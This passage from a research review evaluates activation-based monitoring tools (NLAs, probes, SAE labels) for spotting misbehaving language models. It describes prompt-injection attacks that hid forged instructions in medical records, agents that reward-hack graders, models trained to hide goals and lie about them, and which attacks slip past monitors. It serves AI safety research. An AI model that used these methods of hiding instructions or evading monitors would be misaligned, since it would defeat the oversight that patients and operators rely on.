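| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.09 | 0.30 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.10 | 0.26 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.10 | 0.52 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.18 | 0.72 | −0.08 | −0.31 |

For three of the four models, the NLA reconstructed the fine-tuned activations about as well as the originals. Llama's NLA lost much more accuracy, especially on the secret-word prompts. This is awkward for monitoring because those prompts brought out the behaviour an auditor would be looking for. Llama's NLA started with a higher FVE, though, so its FVE on the fine-tuned versions was still similar to that of Qwen's NLA on the original Qwen.

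Heavier training of a model can make its original NLA unusable. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained from the Qwen2.5 base model on more than 5.5 trillion additional tokens, mostly code, and the original NLA performed so much worse on it that the researchers judged it unusable. The NLA's performance did not change significantly on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B narrowly trained on bad advice, or on one trained to sound more human.

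Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest measuring the activation shift before reusing an NLA, which takes little compute. The shift is an imperfect guide, since its correlation with the change in FVE was −0.74 for Llama but close to zero for Qwen. FVE also misses many false claims, so operators would still need to check descriptions against text or secrets they know.

### Describing what fine-tuning changed

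The NLA can also describe the difference between two models. The researchers run the same prompt through the original and the fine-tuned version and subtract one activation from the other:

Δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

The subtraction cancels what the two have in common, and the remainder should reflect the fine-tuning. An NLA trains only on ordinary activations, so the researchers first checked whether it could describe the results of this kind of arithmetic. They combined activations for single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the most informative position, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the expected word, "queen" in this example, and the descriptions almost never named the subtracted word.

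The method recovered the secret word from neutral prompts for most of the secret-word models. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, in the system prompt and the markers around it. Activations on those tokens are the same whatever the user asks, so an auditor can look for the secret without designing a prompt or generating an answer.

A correct word is useful only if the NLA's descriptions of other models don't also contain it. The researchers counted how often the descriptions of each model contained the secret words of the other 19. These false mentions were rare except for "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song". For Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with a different secret, counting four samples as one description. At that rate, if an auditor who knew the 20 possible words saw "book" in a description, the "book" model would be the source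 only about 12% of the time, even if its own descriptions always contained the word.

Further training on activation differences improved the results. The researchers rewarded the NLA for naming the secret word of six models and tested it on seven others, averaging over all token positions.

| NLA | Correct word, before | Correct word, after | False mentions, before | False mentions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
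| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2% | 35.8% | Mostly below 2%; "leaf" about 5% | Mostly below 2%; "snow" up to 12.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.9% | 10.0% | At most 1%, except "blue" for the "flag" model (6.1%) | At most 1% |

For Qwen, the NLA wrote the correct word much more often without a general rise in false ones, so it hadn't simply learned to mention more nouns. It did develop a tendency to write "snow", which shows why an auditor should compare several fine-tuned models before trusting a word that stands out.

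NLAs did less well when the fine-tuning had no single word to find. For the three models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, an agent read each tool's output and guessed what the training had been about. A grader scored the guesses from 1 to 5. NLAs averaged 2.67, activation oracles 3.18 and the Activation Difference Lens, a method that needs no training, 3.55. An agent that could only question the two models scored 1.80. NLA descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of a text, such as a blog article, and mentioned the subject of the training only in passing.

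Secret-word models are probably an easy case, because the secret affects the activations before the user asks anything. Facts and beliefs that matter only in certain contexts are harder. Tools based on the original model did poorly with the invented biographies used by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, and with a model from Donnelly and colleagues that marks when it suspects it is being tested.

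### Reusing feature labels

A feature label carries over only if the same feature exists in the new model and responds to the same content. Li, Guo and colleagues found some evidence that this holds for closely related models. They took the passages that most strongly activate each Llama-3.1-8B feature and measured how strongly each token's activation pointed in the feature's direction, in that model and in others. The average correlation with the Llama-3.1-8B pattern was 0.94 for Llama-3-8B and 0.89 for the instruction-tuned version. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.001 without a map between the two models' activations.

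A label such as "forged or falsified documents" would therefore probably still fit most of its strongest examples after instruction tuning. But the correlations varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 0.18 for the instruction-tuned model, so some features may have changed. The comparison also leaves out passages that activate the feature only in the new model, and such passages would make the old label too narrow.

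For unrelated models, Kim and colleagues trained a single SAE with 32,768 features on their shared space, so every connected model uses the same feature numbers. The SAE represents each activation with 32 features. When two models processed the same text, about 24 of the 32 were the same (an overlap of about 0.6, measured as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either). The overlap was equally high for pairs that included OLMo, which the SAE had not trained on.

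Features with matching numbers in different models may not have the same meaning. Kim and colleagues give two examples of features whose meanings do match, one for cardinal numbers and one for nationalities. The nationality feature fired on "Pakistani" in Llama, "Swedish" in SmolLM2 and "Egyptian" in OLMo. Both features had overlaps above 0.8, which is higher than the average for pairs of active sets. The main paper gives no label scores, and two clear examples are little evidence about the other features.

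*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a method that writes new labels instead of reusing old ones. An adapter maps a feature's direction in the new model into the verbalizer's space, and the verbalizer describes the feature. This avoids collecting labelled features for every model, but the new labels need as much checking as reused ones would.

An operator can check a reused label by running the ordinary detection test with the new model's activations. Reuse then saves only the expense of writing the label, and Andrylie and colleagues spent far more on scoring their labels than on writing them.

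## Does adding descriptions to other signals catch more?

Adding descriptions to a monitor can improve detection only if they catch bad cases that the monitor misses. If the operator flags a case whenever either signal fires, the operator also gets false alarms from both.

### What a second signal can add

Suppose an operator tests two monitors on 100 bad cases and 1,000 harmless ones. One monitor reads transcripts and flags 70 of the bad cases, and the other reads descriptions and flags 50. Each also flags ten harmless cases, with none flagged by both. The value of combining the monitors depends on how many of the bad cases both of them flag.

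| Overlap between the catches | Caught only from descriptions | Flagged by either | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions catch only what the transcript monitor catches | 0 | 70 | 50 |
| The two monitors miss cases independently | 15 | 85 | 35 |
| The overlap is as small as possible | 30 | 100 | 20 |

Flagging on either signal produces 20 false alarms in every row, and requiring both produces none. In the top row, flagging on either signal doubles the false alarms without catching anything new.

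Even 15 extra catches don't show that the descriptions help, because the operator might have caught as many by lowering the transcript monitor's threshold. If that monitor alone catches 85 bad cases with 20 false alarms, the descriptions have added nothing. A fair comparison therefore holds the false-positive rate fixed.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) combines a monitor based on SAE features with a hand-written sentence parser, on a toy task about sentences in which one of two names appears twice. The feature monitor raised some false alarms, and its false-positive rate roughly doubled with each change in the test sentences. Requiring both monitors to fire removed the false alarms without losing any catches. But this rule can catch only what the parser catches, so the parser must have caught everything by itself. The parser also had no false alarms, so the combination was better than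 the feature monitor alone but no better than the parser alone.

Operators can also combine scores instead of verdicts. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) proposes a system in which a probe scores every conversation and a text classifier, which needs more compute, examines only those with the least decisive scores, taken to be the ones nearest the median. If the classifier can handle a fifth of the traffic, it gets the cases between the 40th and 60th percentiles. Each case's final score is the average of the two, so 0.5 from the probe and 0.9 from the classifier make 0.7. The proposal assumes that the scores contain complementary information and use comparable scales. Selecting cases near the median suits a test set in which half the cases are bad. In ordinary traffic, where perhaps one case in a thousand is bad, the median case is plainly harmless, and the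 operator would do better to select cases near the flagging threshold. A description-based judge could replace the classifier, and then only the activations from the selected cases would need descriptions.

Descriptions may largely overlap with the transcript. Denamganaï cites Anurin's finding that the released NLAs largely summarise their input. A judge reading a summary of the prompt will mostly catch cases it could have caught from the prompt itself. Denamganaï also notes that a monitor is guaranteed to have at least as much information as a transcript monitor only if it reads the transcript too. A monitor that reads only activations can do worse, because an activation may omit details of the text. He recommends reporting every activation-based score as a gain over the transcript monitor.

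### Combining descriptions with one another

Combining several descriptions of one case differs from adding descriptions to a probe or a transcript monitor. It can fill gaps and average out random errors, but the descriptions all come from the same verbalizer, so they share its systematic errors.

Describing more tokens helps when the relevant information is spread out. In Bauer and colleagues' test where an oracle explained why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the oracle needed activations from about 20 tokens to match the answers Qwen3-8B gave from the full text. The rate of invented details also fell roughly in proportion to the number of activations supplied.

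Using five neighbouring layers instead of one helped most on tasks that compare two models, but Bauer and colleagues think most of the benefit comes from choosing a single good layer, at around 65% of the model's depth. A bad choice can greatly reduce accuracy. When Torrielli and colleagues compared layers for the secret-word task on Qwen3.6-27B, the oracle was right 41% of the time with activations from three-quarters of the way through the model and only 6% with activations from the middle.

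Sampling several answers and keeping those that agree makes the remaining answers more reliable, but it also discards many correct ones. On the secret-word task, the filter Bauer and colleagues used left about 18 correct answers per 100 cases, compared with about 47 without it. An investigator choosing which lead to follow may accept that loss, but a monitor that used the filter to decide what to flag would miss most of the secrets the oracle can name.

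None of these gains shows that the stack contains anything beyond the text. Early in their project, Bauer and colleagues trained a control model on the same objective as the oracle, but gave it the preceding text instead of activations. It performed about as well as the oracle. They ran the control only once and don't regard it as strong evidence. They write that if the result held on every task, oracles would be no more useful for monitoring than a model that reads the text, though they could still help researchers learn what a particular activation contains.

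### Tampering with medical models

Hauke and colleagues compared descriptions with answers as ways to detect prompt injection in medical models. They hid one of two instructions in a patient's record or beneath a medical image. One instruction led the model to leave diagnoses out of a summary, and the other led it to favour particular drugs while appearing neutral. Each was written either as an institutional style guide in plain language or as a forged system message. The two instructions, two formats and two types of case (50 written records and 19 images) made eight attack conditions, and they also kept an untouched version of every case.

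Gemma-3-27B answered the medical question. A second pass over the input and answer produced an activation for each token of the answer, and the released NLA for that model described each activation. A judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, read the combined descriptions for each case and decided whether someone had tampered with the input. Separately, it made the same decision based on the answer. The judge's instructions listed the general categories of attack in the study, so the results measure detection of known attack types.

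The judge caught more attacks from the descriptions in all eight conditions.

| Attack | Input | Delivery | Caught from descriptions | Caught from the answer | Caught only from the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted diagnoses | Text | Style guide | 49 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0 |
| Omitted diagnoses | Text | Forged message | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 0 |
| Omitted diagnoses | Image | Style guide | 18 of 19 | 4 of 19 | 0 |
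| Omitted diagnoses | Image | Forged message | 15 of 19 | 6 of 19 | 0 |
| Favoured drugs | Text | Style guide | 39 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 1 |
| Favoured drugs | Text | Forged message | 7 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 |
| Favoured drugs | Image | Style guide | 18 of 19 | 10 of 19 | 0 |
| Favoured drugs | Image | Forged message | 15 of 19 | 4 of 19 | 1 |

Hauke and colleagues state the counts in the last column only for the two text conditions with omitted diagnoses. The other counts can be worked out from their significance tests, which depend only on the cases where the two verdicts differ. In the first condition with favoured drugs, for example, 28 catches from the descriptions alone and one from the answer alone give the reported p-value of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. Counts of 27 and zero would give 1.5 × 10⁻⁸.

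Flagging a case when either the descriptions or the answer revealed an attack would have caught only slightly more attacks than using the descriptions alone. In the clearest condition, the descriptions revealed 49 attacks and the answers revealed two of the same 49, so combining them would have added none. Across all eight conditions, the descriptions caught 206 of 276 attacks, the answers caught 39, and flagging on either would have caught 208. On the 138 untouched cases, the judge raised three false alarms from the descriptions and three from the answers. Flagging on either would have raised between four and six, so the two extra catches would have come with one to three extra false alarms. Requiring both signals would have caught only 37 attacks.

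An operator who had been checking only the answers would have caught 169 more cases by adding the descriptions. That counts as a success for combining signals only if reading answers alone is a realistic starting point.

### Where the descriptions failed

The most covert attack also changed the model's behaviour most reliably. When the researchers forged a message in a written record to favour certain drugs, the model recommended the main target drug in all 50 cases, and no answer mentioned an instruction. The judge caught seven of these attacks from the descriptions and none from the answers. Combining the two signals can't help here, because both miss the other 43.

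The style guide was easier to detect partly because the model's answers often revealed it. In 30 of the 50 written cases, the answer justified the choice of drug by citing an institutional prescribing note, and 11 of the 12 answers the judge flagged contained such a remark.

In another condition, the descriptions seem to have revealed the instruction rather than its effect. Forged messages in images led the model to recommend the main target drug in only nine of 19 cases, but the judge flagged 15 of the 19 from the descriptions. So in at least six flagged cases the model didn't recommend that drug, though it may have followed the instruction in some other way. Such flags are useful to an operator who wants to block tampering. They also fit the view that the verbalizer recovers text from the input.

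Hauke and colleagues repeated the written cases on Llama-3.3-70B with that model's own NLA. The result for omitted diagnoses held up well. The judge caught 49 of 50 style guides and all 50 forged messages from the descriptions, and flagged three of 50 untouched records. It caught 13 style guides and no forged messages from the answers. Those 13 style guides were also caught from the descriptions, so flagging on either signal would again have caught no more than the descriptions did.

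For favoured drugs, the descriptions of Llama's activations revealed much less. The judge flagged 17 of 50 style guides and six of 50 forged messages, but it also flagged six of 50 untouched records, so the forged messages left no measurable trace. With a 12% false-positive rate, almost all of the monitor's alarms would be false in a hospital where tampering is rare.

### Comparisons missing from the medical study

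No judge in the study could read the input to look for the hidden instruction. Withholding the input protects the judge from following that instruction, but Hauke and colleagues didn't measure how often a judge with the input would be misled or how many attacks it would catch.

Hauke and colleagues also ran no probe on these cases. They cite PIShield, a linear classifier trained on activations, which in its own tests missed 1.4% of prompt injections on average and raised false alarms on 0.5% of clean inputs. Those figures come from different attacks, so they aren't comparable with the ones in the table, but they do show that a probe is a serious alternative to descriptions. A probe also takes less compute to run. Hauke and colleagues suggest that adding a lightweight numerical classifier could close the gap on forged messages, but haven't tried it.

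Better readers also detected more attacks from the answers. Two physicians judged 234 of Gemma's answers using the automated judge's instructions and, like the judge, without seeing the input. They flagged almost none of the summaries with omitted diagnoses, so those answers did conceal the attack. For favoured drugs in the image cases, however, they flagged on average 87% of the answers altered by a style guide and 74% of those altered by a forged message, compared with 53% and 21% for the automated judge. The descriptions, at 95% and 79%, were not significantly ahead of the physicians. Much of the descriptions' apparent advantage in these two conditions came from the automated judge's weakness at reading answers.

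A smaller experiment in the same study tested whether descriptions show a safety concern before the model answers. Gemma received 20 openly unsafe medical requests and 20 harmless ones. It refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with the other six. Descriptions written while the model was still reading included a safety concern for 11 of the 14 requests it later refused and for none of the harmless ones. The concern also appeared for the requests it went on to fulfil. A monitor could therefore flag a request before the model writes anything, which is impossible for a monitor that reads only the answer. But a judge that reads an openly unsafe request can do the same, and Hauke and colleagues warn that the signal would probably fire on sensitive but legitimate medical questions.

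### Describing the monitor's own activations

In a July 2026 experiment, two researchers used descriptions of the monitor's internal features instead of those of the agent it was watching. The monitor's task was to detect reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the grader without doing the work, for example by writing a file that contains the two phrases a test looks for. A weak model may miss the hack in its verdict even though its activations contain signs of it, and the researchers tested whether descriptions could recover those signs.

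Three small models with released NLAs, one from the Qwen family and two from Gemma, monitored transcripts that stronger models had produced. The transcripts came from three collections, TRACE, MALT and Terminal-Wrench. Terminal-Wrench has three versions of each transcript: the original, one with incriminating remarks rewritten, and one with only tool calls and their results. Because a monitor's activations depend only on its weights and the transcript, the descriptions couldn't reveal anything hidden in the agent and could only help a weak monitor make better use of what it had read.

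The researchers first described the monitor's activations at eight evenly spaced positions in each transcript. An untrained reader, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, did little better than chance at identifying hacks from these descriptions. Much of the failure came from the descriptions. For one task, the descriptions from a hack and from an honest solution were almost the same, and both were about the format of command-line output. Larger readers, with up to seven billion parameters, extracted more from the descriptions for 200 MALT transcripts.

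The researchers also trained a reader, a simple classifier that weighs the words in the descriptions. It detected hacks better than the monitor's stated verdict on MALT, but not on the other two collections.

They then asked the monitor whether the agent had cheated and described the activation at the position of its yes-or-no answer. This worked at least as well as describing the eight positions and needed fewer descriptions. The trained reader now beat the stated verdict everywhere except on the original Terminal-Wrench transcripts. Some of this advantage may come from the training rather than the descriptions, since the reader had learned from labelled examples and the model that gave the verdict had not.

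A probe on the activation at the same position did best overall. A trained reader of the monitor's written reasoning also beat the descriptions on average, and it corrected more of their errors than they did of its. Still, the descriptions revealed some hacks that the written reasoning didn't, which the researchers see as a reason to combine the two.

The researchers suggested sending doubtful cases from one classifier to the other, but didn't build or measure such a combination. The hacks that only one classifier caught are weaker evidence than they may appear. If a monitor that reads written reasoning catches 80 of 100 hacks, a second monitor that flags a tenth of all transcripts at random would still catch two of the other 20 on average. It would also raise false alarms on a tenth of the honest transcripts. To show that descriptions complement written reasoning, researchers would have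 to count the extra false alarms too.

The trained reader needs labelled examples of reward hacking, so it also loses the main practical advantage that descriptions have over a probe. An operator who has those examples can train the probe, which did better.

### Which tokens to describe

A long transcript can have tens of thousands of tokens, and most are little help in telling whether the model misbehaved. If the only revealing passage takes up 40 of 4,000 tokens, eight evenly spaced positions have an 8% chance of hitting it. Hauke and colleagues avoided the problem by describing every token of the answer, which is possible for a short medical summary but would take a lot of compute for an agent that works for hours.

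In the reward-hacking experiment, choosing positions by the model's attention, which shows which earlier tokens it is drawing on, did no better than spacing them evenly.

Asking the model a question has worked better. It makes the model bring together information from across the transcript at one known position. Each question requires extra processing, though usually not much. The activations at that position also reflect the model's response to being questioned, so they aren't a record of what it was representing when it acted.

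*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to agents, using probes. The researchers stop an agent after each tool call and insert a question about its conduct, such as whether it did anything the user had not requested. They supply the answer "Yes" and then the answer "No", and use the difference between the probe's two scores, which removes any tendency to score one kind of transcript high whatever the answer. On long tasks, a general question caused too many false positives, so they had to ask specifically about a hidden side task. This requires the operator to know what to look for, which open-ended descriptions are meant to make unnecessary.

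### Combining a prompt with a probe

Tillman and Mossing show that stacking can work without descriptions. In their method, called prompted probing, GPT-4o processes a passage followed by a question, such as whether the passage contains violence. A probe reads the activation at the last token, just before the model would answer. An ordinary probe reads the activation at the last token of the passage, with no question added.

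The prompted probe outperformed the ordinary one, most of all when labelled examples were scarce. It also performed relatively well when the researchers trained it on English passages and tested it on other languages. Placing the question after the passage reduces computation, because the model can process the passage once and reuse that work for every question. With a 1,000-token passage and ten questions of 30 tokens each, the model processes 1,300 tokens instead of 10,300.

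Combining the monitors' verdicts helped much less. Tillman and Mossing trained a second classifier on the prompted probe's score and the model's own preference for "Yes" over "No". It performed about as well as the better of the two alone. The model's answer seems to have contained no useful signal that the better monitor lacked. Adding a prompt before the probe helps because it changes what the activations contain, whereas combining the probe's score with the model's answer uses much the same information twice.

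Their baseline may be too weak, since they put little effort into wording the question and didn't let the model reason before answering. They also observed informally that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for content moderation on other data, matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on harassment and violence.

### SAE features as inputs to a classifier

SAE features are another way to combine readable parts with a trained monitor. Tillman and Mossing took each feature's highest strength in a passage, kept the 1,000 features whose average strengths differed most between good and bad examples, and trained a logistic regression on those. Taking the maximum lets one revealing token count even if it is far from the end of the passage. It made probes on raw activations worse, though, presumably because a single entry in a raw activation has no consistent meaning.

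With enough labelled data, these classifiers did about as well as prompted probes and better than ordinary ones, without having to process a question. They did worse on film reviews when there were few labelled examples, probably because the model gathers a review's sentiment at the last token and the earlier tokens mostly add noise. They also transferred less reliably. When the test passages differed from the training passages in language or format, the classifiers' performance dropped more than an ordinary probe's in two of four comparisons. Tillman and Mossing note that Kantamneni et al. (2025) and Smith et al. (2025) found that SAE-based classifiers rarely beat the best alternative.

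Adding a task prompt to the SAE features also didn't substantially improve harassment detection over the features alone. The test set had 149 passages with harassment and 373 without, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed.

The classifier behind these results uses the strengths of features, not their labels, so adding labels wouldn't help it catch more. Labels help people understand why it raised a flag, which is easier when it uses few features. For harassment, ten features were competitive when training data was plentiful, and a reviewer can read ten labels in a minute. An operator could therefore get a readable monitor for that task with little loss of accuracy.

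### How strong the other signals already are

A new signal can add less when the existing ones are good. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts labelled for whether the assistant states something it has reason to believe is false. They tested the probes on agents that had secretly received a harmful side task, in two sets of simulated computer environments. They compared the probes with language models that monitored the agents' actions but could not see their written reasoning.

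| Test | Episodes | Best text monitor (AUROC) | Best probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 700 | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| BashArena | 3,140 | 0.976 | 0.980 |

On SHADE-Arena, the text monitor ranks 23 of every 1,000 pairs wrongly and the probe 13. To improve on these results, descriptions would have to help with some of those pairs. The text monitors might have done better if they had seen the agents' reasoning, and the comparison left out some leading commercial models because they refused too many of the requests. A monitor with an AUROC this high can still miss many cases at a strict threshold, so there may be more room for improvement than the averages indicate.

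Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a case where no transcript monitor could succeed. Two fine-tuned models both deny having a particular hidden goal, and one of them is lying. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts look the same, but the probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and raised false alarms on 3% of the honest denials. Activations can therefore add a lot to a transcript monitor in cases like this. But this evidence supports using probes, and descriptions would help an operator who already has a good probe only if they revealed something it misses.

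### Monitors with and without the extra signal

Most of these experiments compare one signal with another. A direct test would measure the same monitor's performance with and without descriptions. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) ran such a test for probes, giving a monitor the transcript with and without a probe's score. According to Denamganaï, adding the score helped only weakly, and it hurt performance on the one dataset where the visible text already made clear whether the model was lying. An irrelevant score can evidently make a monitor misjudge text it would otherwise have judged correctly.

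The closest equivalent for descriptions is a test by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, which found that descriptions didn't help a strong model predict the effects of prompt edits. The comparison was well controlled, but it tested explanations of ordinary behaviour, which is a different task from catching misbehaviour. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* found a small gain from original activations, but it studied trained monitors that produce no descriptions.

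There is very little evidence on whether combining descriptions with other signals catches more. Neither the medical study nor the reward-hacking experiment measured a combined monitor, and neither gave a judge both the full transcript and descriptions of the target model's activations. Readers can use the medical study's counts to work out the results of combining descriptions with the answer, but not with any other signal, and the answer was the weaker of the two throughout.

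A proper test would need more cases than these studies had. Suppose that adding descriptions catches an extra 2% of attacks and misses none that were caught without them, at the same false-positive rate. In the test that Hauke and colleagues used, the difference would be significant at the usual 5% level only with at least six extra catches, and researchers would need about 300 attacks to expect six. They would also need many harmless cases, because a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate wrongly flags only about ten in 1,000.

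Denamganaï proposes a test of whether a monitor catches more because it has the activations or because it is better at reading the conversation. Researchers would test one model with both the conversation and the activations, then test it again without the activations. In some cases, they would add vectors that change the activations but not the transcript. The same design would work with descriptions in place of raw activations. Including a probe's score both with and without the descriptions would show whether the descriptions add any information beyond the score.

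## Do descriptions help a reviewer decide what a flag means?

Even if descriptions don't help a monitor catch anything new, they could still save reviewers work after a flag. When misbehaviour is rare, most of the cases a monitor flags are harmless, and a reviewer has to sort them from the real ones.

### The arithmetic of rare cases

Suppose an operator monitors 100,000 conversations, of which 100 are bad. A probe catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That makes 90 true flags and 999 false ones, so a reviewer who examined them all would find a real problem in about one in twelve.

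Now suppose a reader, either a person or a language model, uses descriptions of each flagged case to decide whether to keep it.

| Reader | True flags left | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Keeps 80% of true flags and 10% of false ones | 72 | 100 | 42% |
| Keeps 80% of true flags and 60% of false ones | 72 | 599 | 11% |

The improvement depends on the ratio between the share of true flags the reader keeps and the share of false flags the reader keeps. The probe alone gives about 0.09 true flags for every false one. If the reader keeps 80% of the true flags and 10% of the false ones, this rises eightfold, to 0.72. If the reader keeps 80% of the true flags but 60% of the false ones, it rises only to 0.12.

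A description could mislead a reviewer by seeming to confirm a probe's mistake. If a deception probe flags a customer's complaint about a dishonest salesman, a verbalizer given the same activations will probably mention dishonesty too. The description would be accurate, but a reviewer who took it as confirmation would keep a false flag.

Both readers also discard 18 real problems. The operator could avoid this by using descriptions only to decide which flags to examine first. The gain in precision matters only if raising the probe's threshold couldn't achieve the same gain.

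Researchers have measured rates like the probe's. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe caught 94% of lies about a hidden goal, with 3% false alarms. The rates for the description reader are invented. The closest real figures come from Hauke and colleagues' medical study, where descriptions revealed 206 of 276 attacks and caused three false alarms on 138 untouched cases. But their judge examined every case. A reader who sees only flagged cases has a harder job, because the harmless ones have already set off a false alarm in one monitor.

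The example's rate of one bad case in 1,000 may also be too high for a deployed model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, the company's published report on the model's capabilities and safety tests, reports that offline monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. The true rate could be higher, since monitoring misses some cases. At one in a million, the probe in the example would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each bad case, and even the better reader would leave 1,000 of them. In a September 2026 system card that covers Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes incidents that occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At a rate of 0.01%, the better reader would raise precision from about 1% to 7%.

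### A probe that flags and labels that explain

An operator can let a probe decide what to flag and then show the reviewer feature labels for the flagged prompts. Rahman, in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, calls this design InterpGuard. It comes out of SAEGuardBench, which compares eight ways to detect jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) on six datasets and four models. Classifiers trained on SAE features did worse than probes on raw activations every time.

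| Model | AUROC with raw activations | AUROC with SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, an earlier study of the same question, also found that SAEs didn't seem to help, even when training data was scarce or badly labelled.

InterpGuard therefore uses raw activations to flag prompts. Its probe had an AUROC of 0.957 on jailbreak datasets held out from training. For each flagged prompt, the system runs the activations through an SAE, finds the most active features and looks up their labels on Neuronpedia, a public website.

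Rahman reports that 98% of harmful samples had a safety concept among their top ten features. To know whether this helps, a reviewer also needs the share of harmless flagged prompts that have one. Rahman's project page, which presents the work as a preprint, doesn't give that share. The table shows how different shares would change the results for the example's 90 true flags and 999 false ones if the reviewer kept only the prompts with a safety concept.

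| Harmless flagged prompts with a safety concept | Flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,037 | 8.5% |
| 50% | 588 | 15% |
| 10% | 188 | 47% |

The share could well be high. A probe for harmful requests is most likely to wrongly flag prompts that resemble them, such as a nurse's question about overdoses, and labels about drugs or danger would describe those prompts accurately. Coincidence could also raise the share if many labels count as safety concepts. If each of the ten features independently had a one-in-ten chance of counting, 65% of all prompts would have at least one feature that counted.

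Even a low share wouldn't mean that the labels explain the flag. Rahman thinks SAEs detect jailbreaks poorly because their training favors reconstructing the directions in which activations vary most. SAEs can therefore lose low-variance directions that separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. In one analysis, one component of the safety-related directions accounted for 13% of the variance in the SAE's reconstruction and 58% of the variance in what it left out. If the probe relies on directions the SAE loses, the labels describe the prompt but don't explain why it was flagged.

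An operator can check this when the probe is linear and reads the same layer as the SAE. The probe multiplies the activation x by a fixed vector w, and the SAE splits x into a constant b, features with strengths f and directions d, and a remainder e. The score therefore splits in the same way:

w · x = w · b + f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + … + w · e

A feature's term is its contribution to the score. If a flagged prompt scores 5 and the features contribute only 1, the other 4 comes from parts of the activation that have no label. InterpGuard ranks features by strength, but ranking them by contribution would give the reviewer a more relevant list.

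The labels may also be too coarse. A general-purpose label might cover both a request for a poison and a question about treating poisoning. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) says that safety concepts come up infrequently and that explaining features in detail is prohibitively expensive.

Probes can also check descriptions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) fits a linear probe for each kind of fact a description might state. If the probe contradicts the description with more than 90% confidence, the system marks the claim as false. If the probe is less confident, the system makes no judgement. All 27 claims it marked were false, but with so few claims, the long-run share of marked claims that are false could be as low as about 90%.

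On an ordinary target model, the system couldn't judge most claims. On a target model trained to keep the relevant facts readable in its activations, it could judge every claim about text before the activation, and none of the 1,200 claims was false. This is useful for facts chosen in advance, but reviewers often read descriptions hoping to find something nobody anticipated.

### Agents that audit a whole model

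Audits of whole models provide the closest measured evidence on whether descriptions help an investigator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited supposed biases in reward models. According to Anthropic, an agent with an NLA but no access to the training data found this root cause in 12% to 15% of runs. Without an NLA, it succeeded in fewer than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

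An operator could repeat such an audit. If each run independently had a 13% chance of success, ten runs would have a 75% chance of including at least one success, compared with 26% if each run had a 3% chance. But the operator wouldn't know which of the ten reports was right, and would have to test the explanation in each.

The NLA raised the agent's success rate when the agent could search all the training data, including the examples from later training stages, but not when it could search only the pretraining documents. Agents with only the pretraining documents did better than those with all the data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is because the agents with all the data expected misbehaviour to come from later training and so mostly searched there. SAE labels didn't reliably help in any of these conditions.

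The NLA also didn't significantly raise the number of odd behaviours the agent found. It mainly helped the agent connect a behaviour it had already seen to its cause. That is encouraging for reviewing flags, because a reviewer starts with a behaviour and needs an explanation.

The scoring may favour NLAs somewhat. A report succeeded if it established that the target model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon. The researchers took the grading instructions from earlier work and added a clause crediting evidence from the model's internals, because the old version had undervalued reports that used it. They adjusted the instructions until the grader, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with two researchers on 22 reports. The added clause is reasonable, but an agent that can only talk to a secretive model has few ways to get such evidence.

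### AuditBench, tool by tool

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared more tools on many more models in *AuditBench*, but did not test NLAs. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents about the model. The researchers then trained each version not to admit to its behaviour, using one of two methods.

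An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, for 896 runs per set. It ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. In the table, a scaffolded tool has a helper model write 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, so the agent doesn't have to.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
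|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | Makes the target continue a given opening, write the user's next message or continue raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | As above, with many inputs | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | As above, with many inputs | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | As above, with many inputs | 51.6% |
| Petri | Supplies summaries of 50 conversations between the target and an automated auditor | 30.9% |
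| Honesty steering | Adds a vector to the activations that should make the target more honest | 22.3% |

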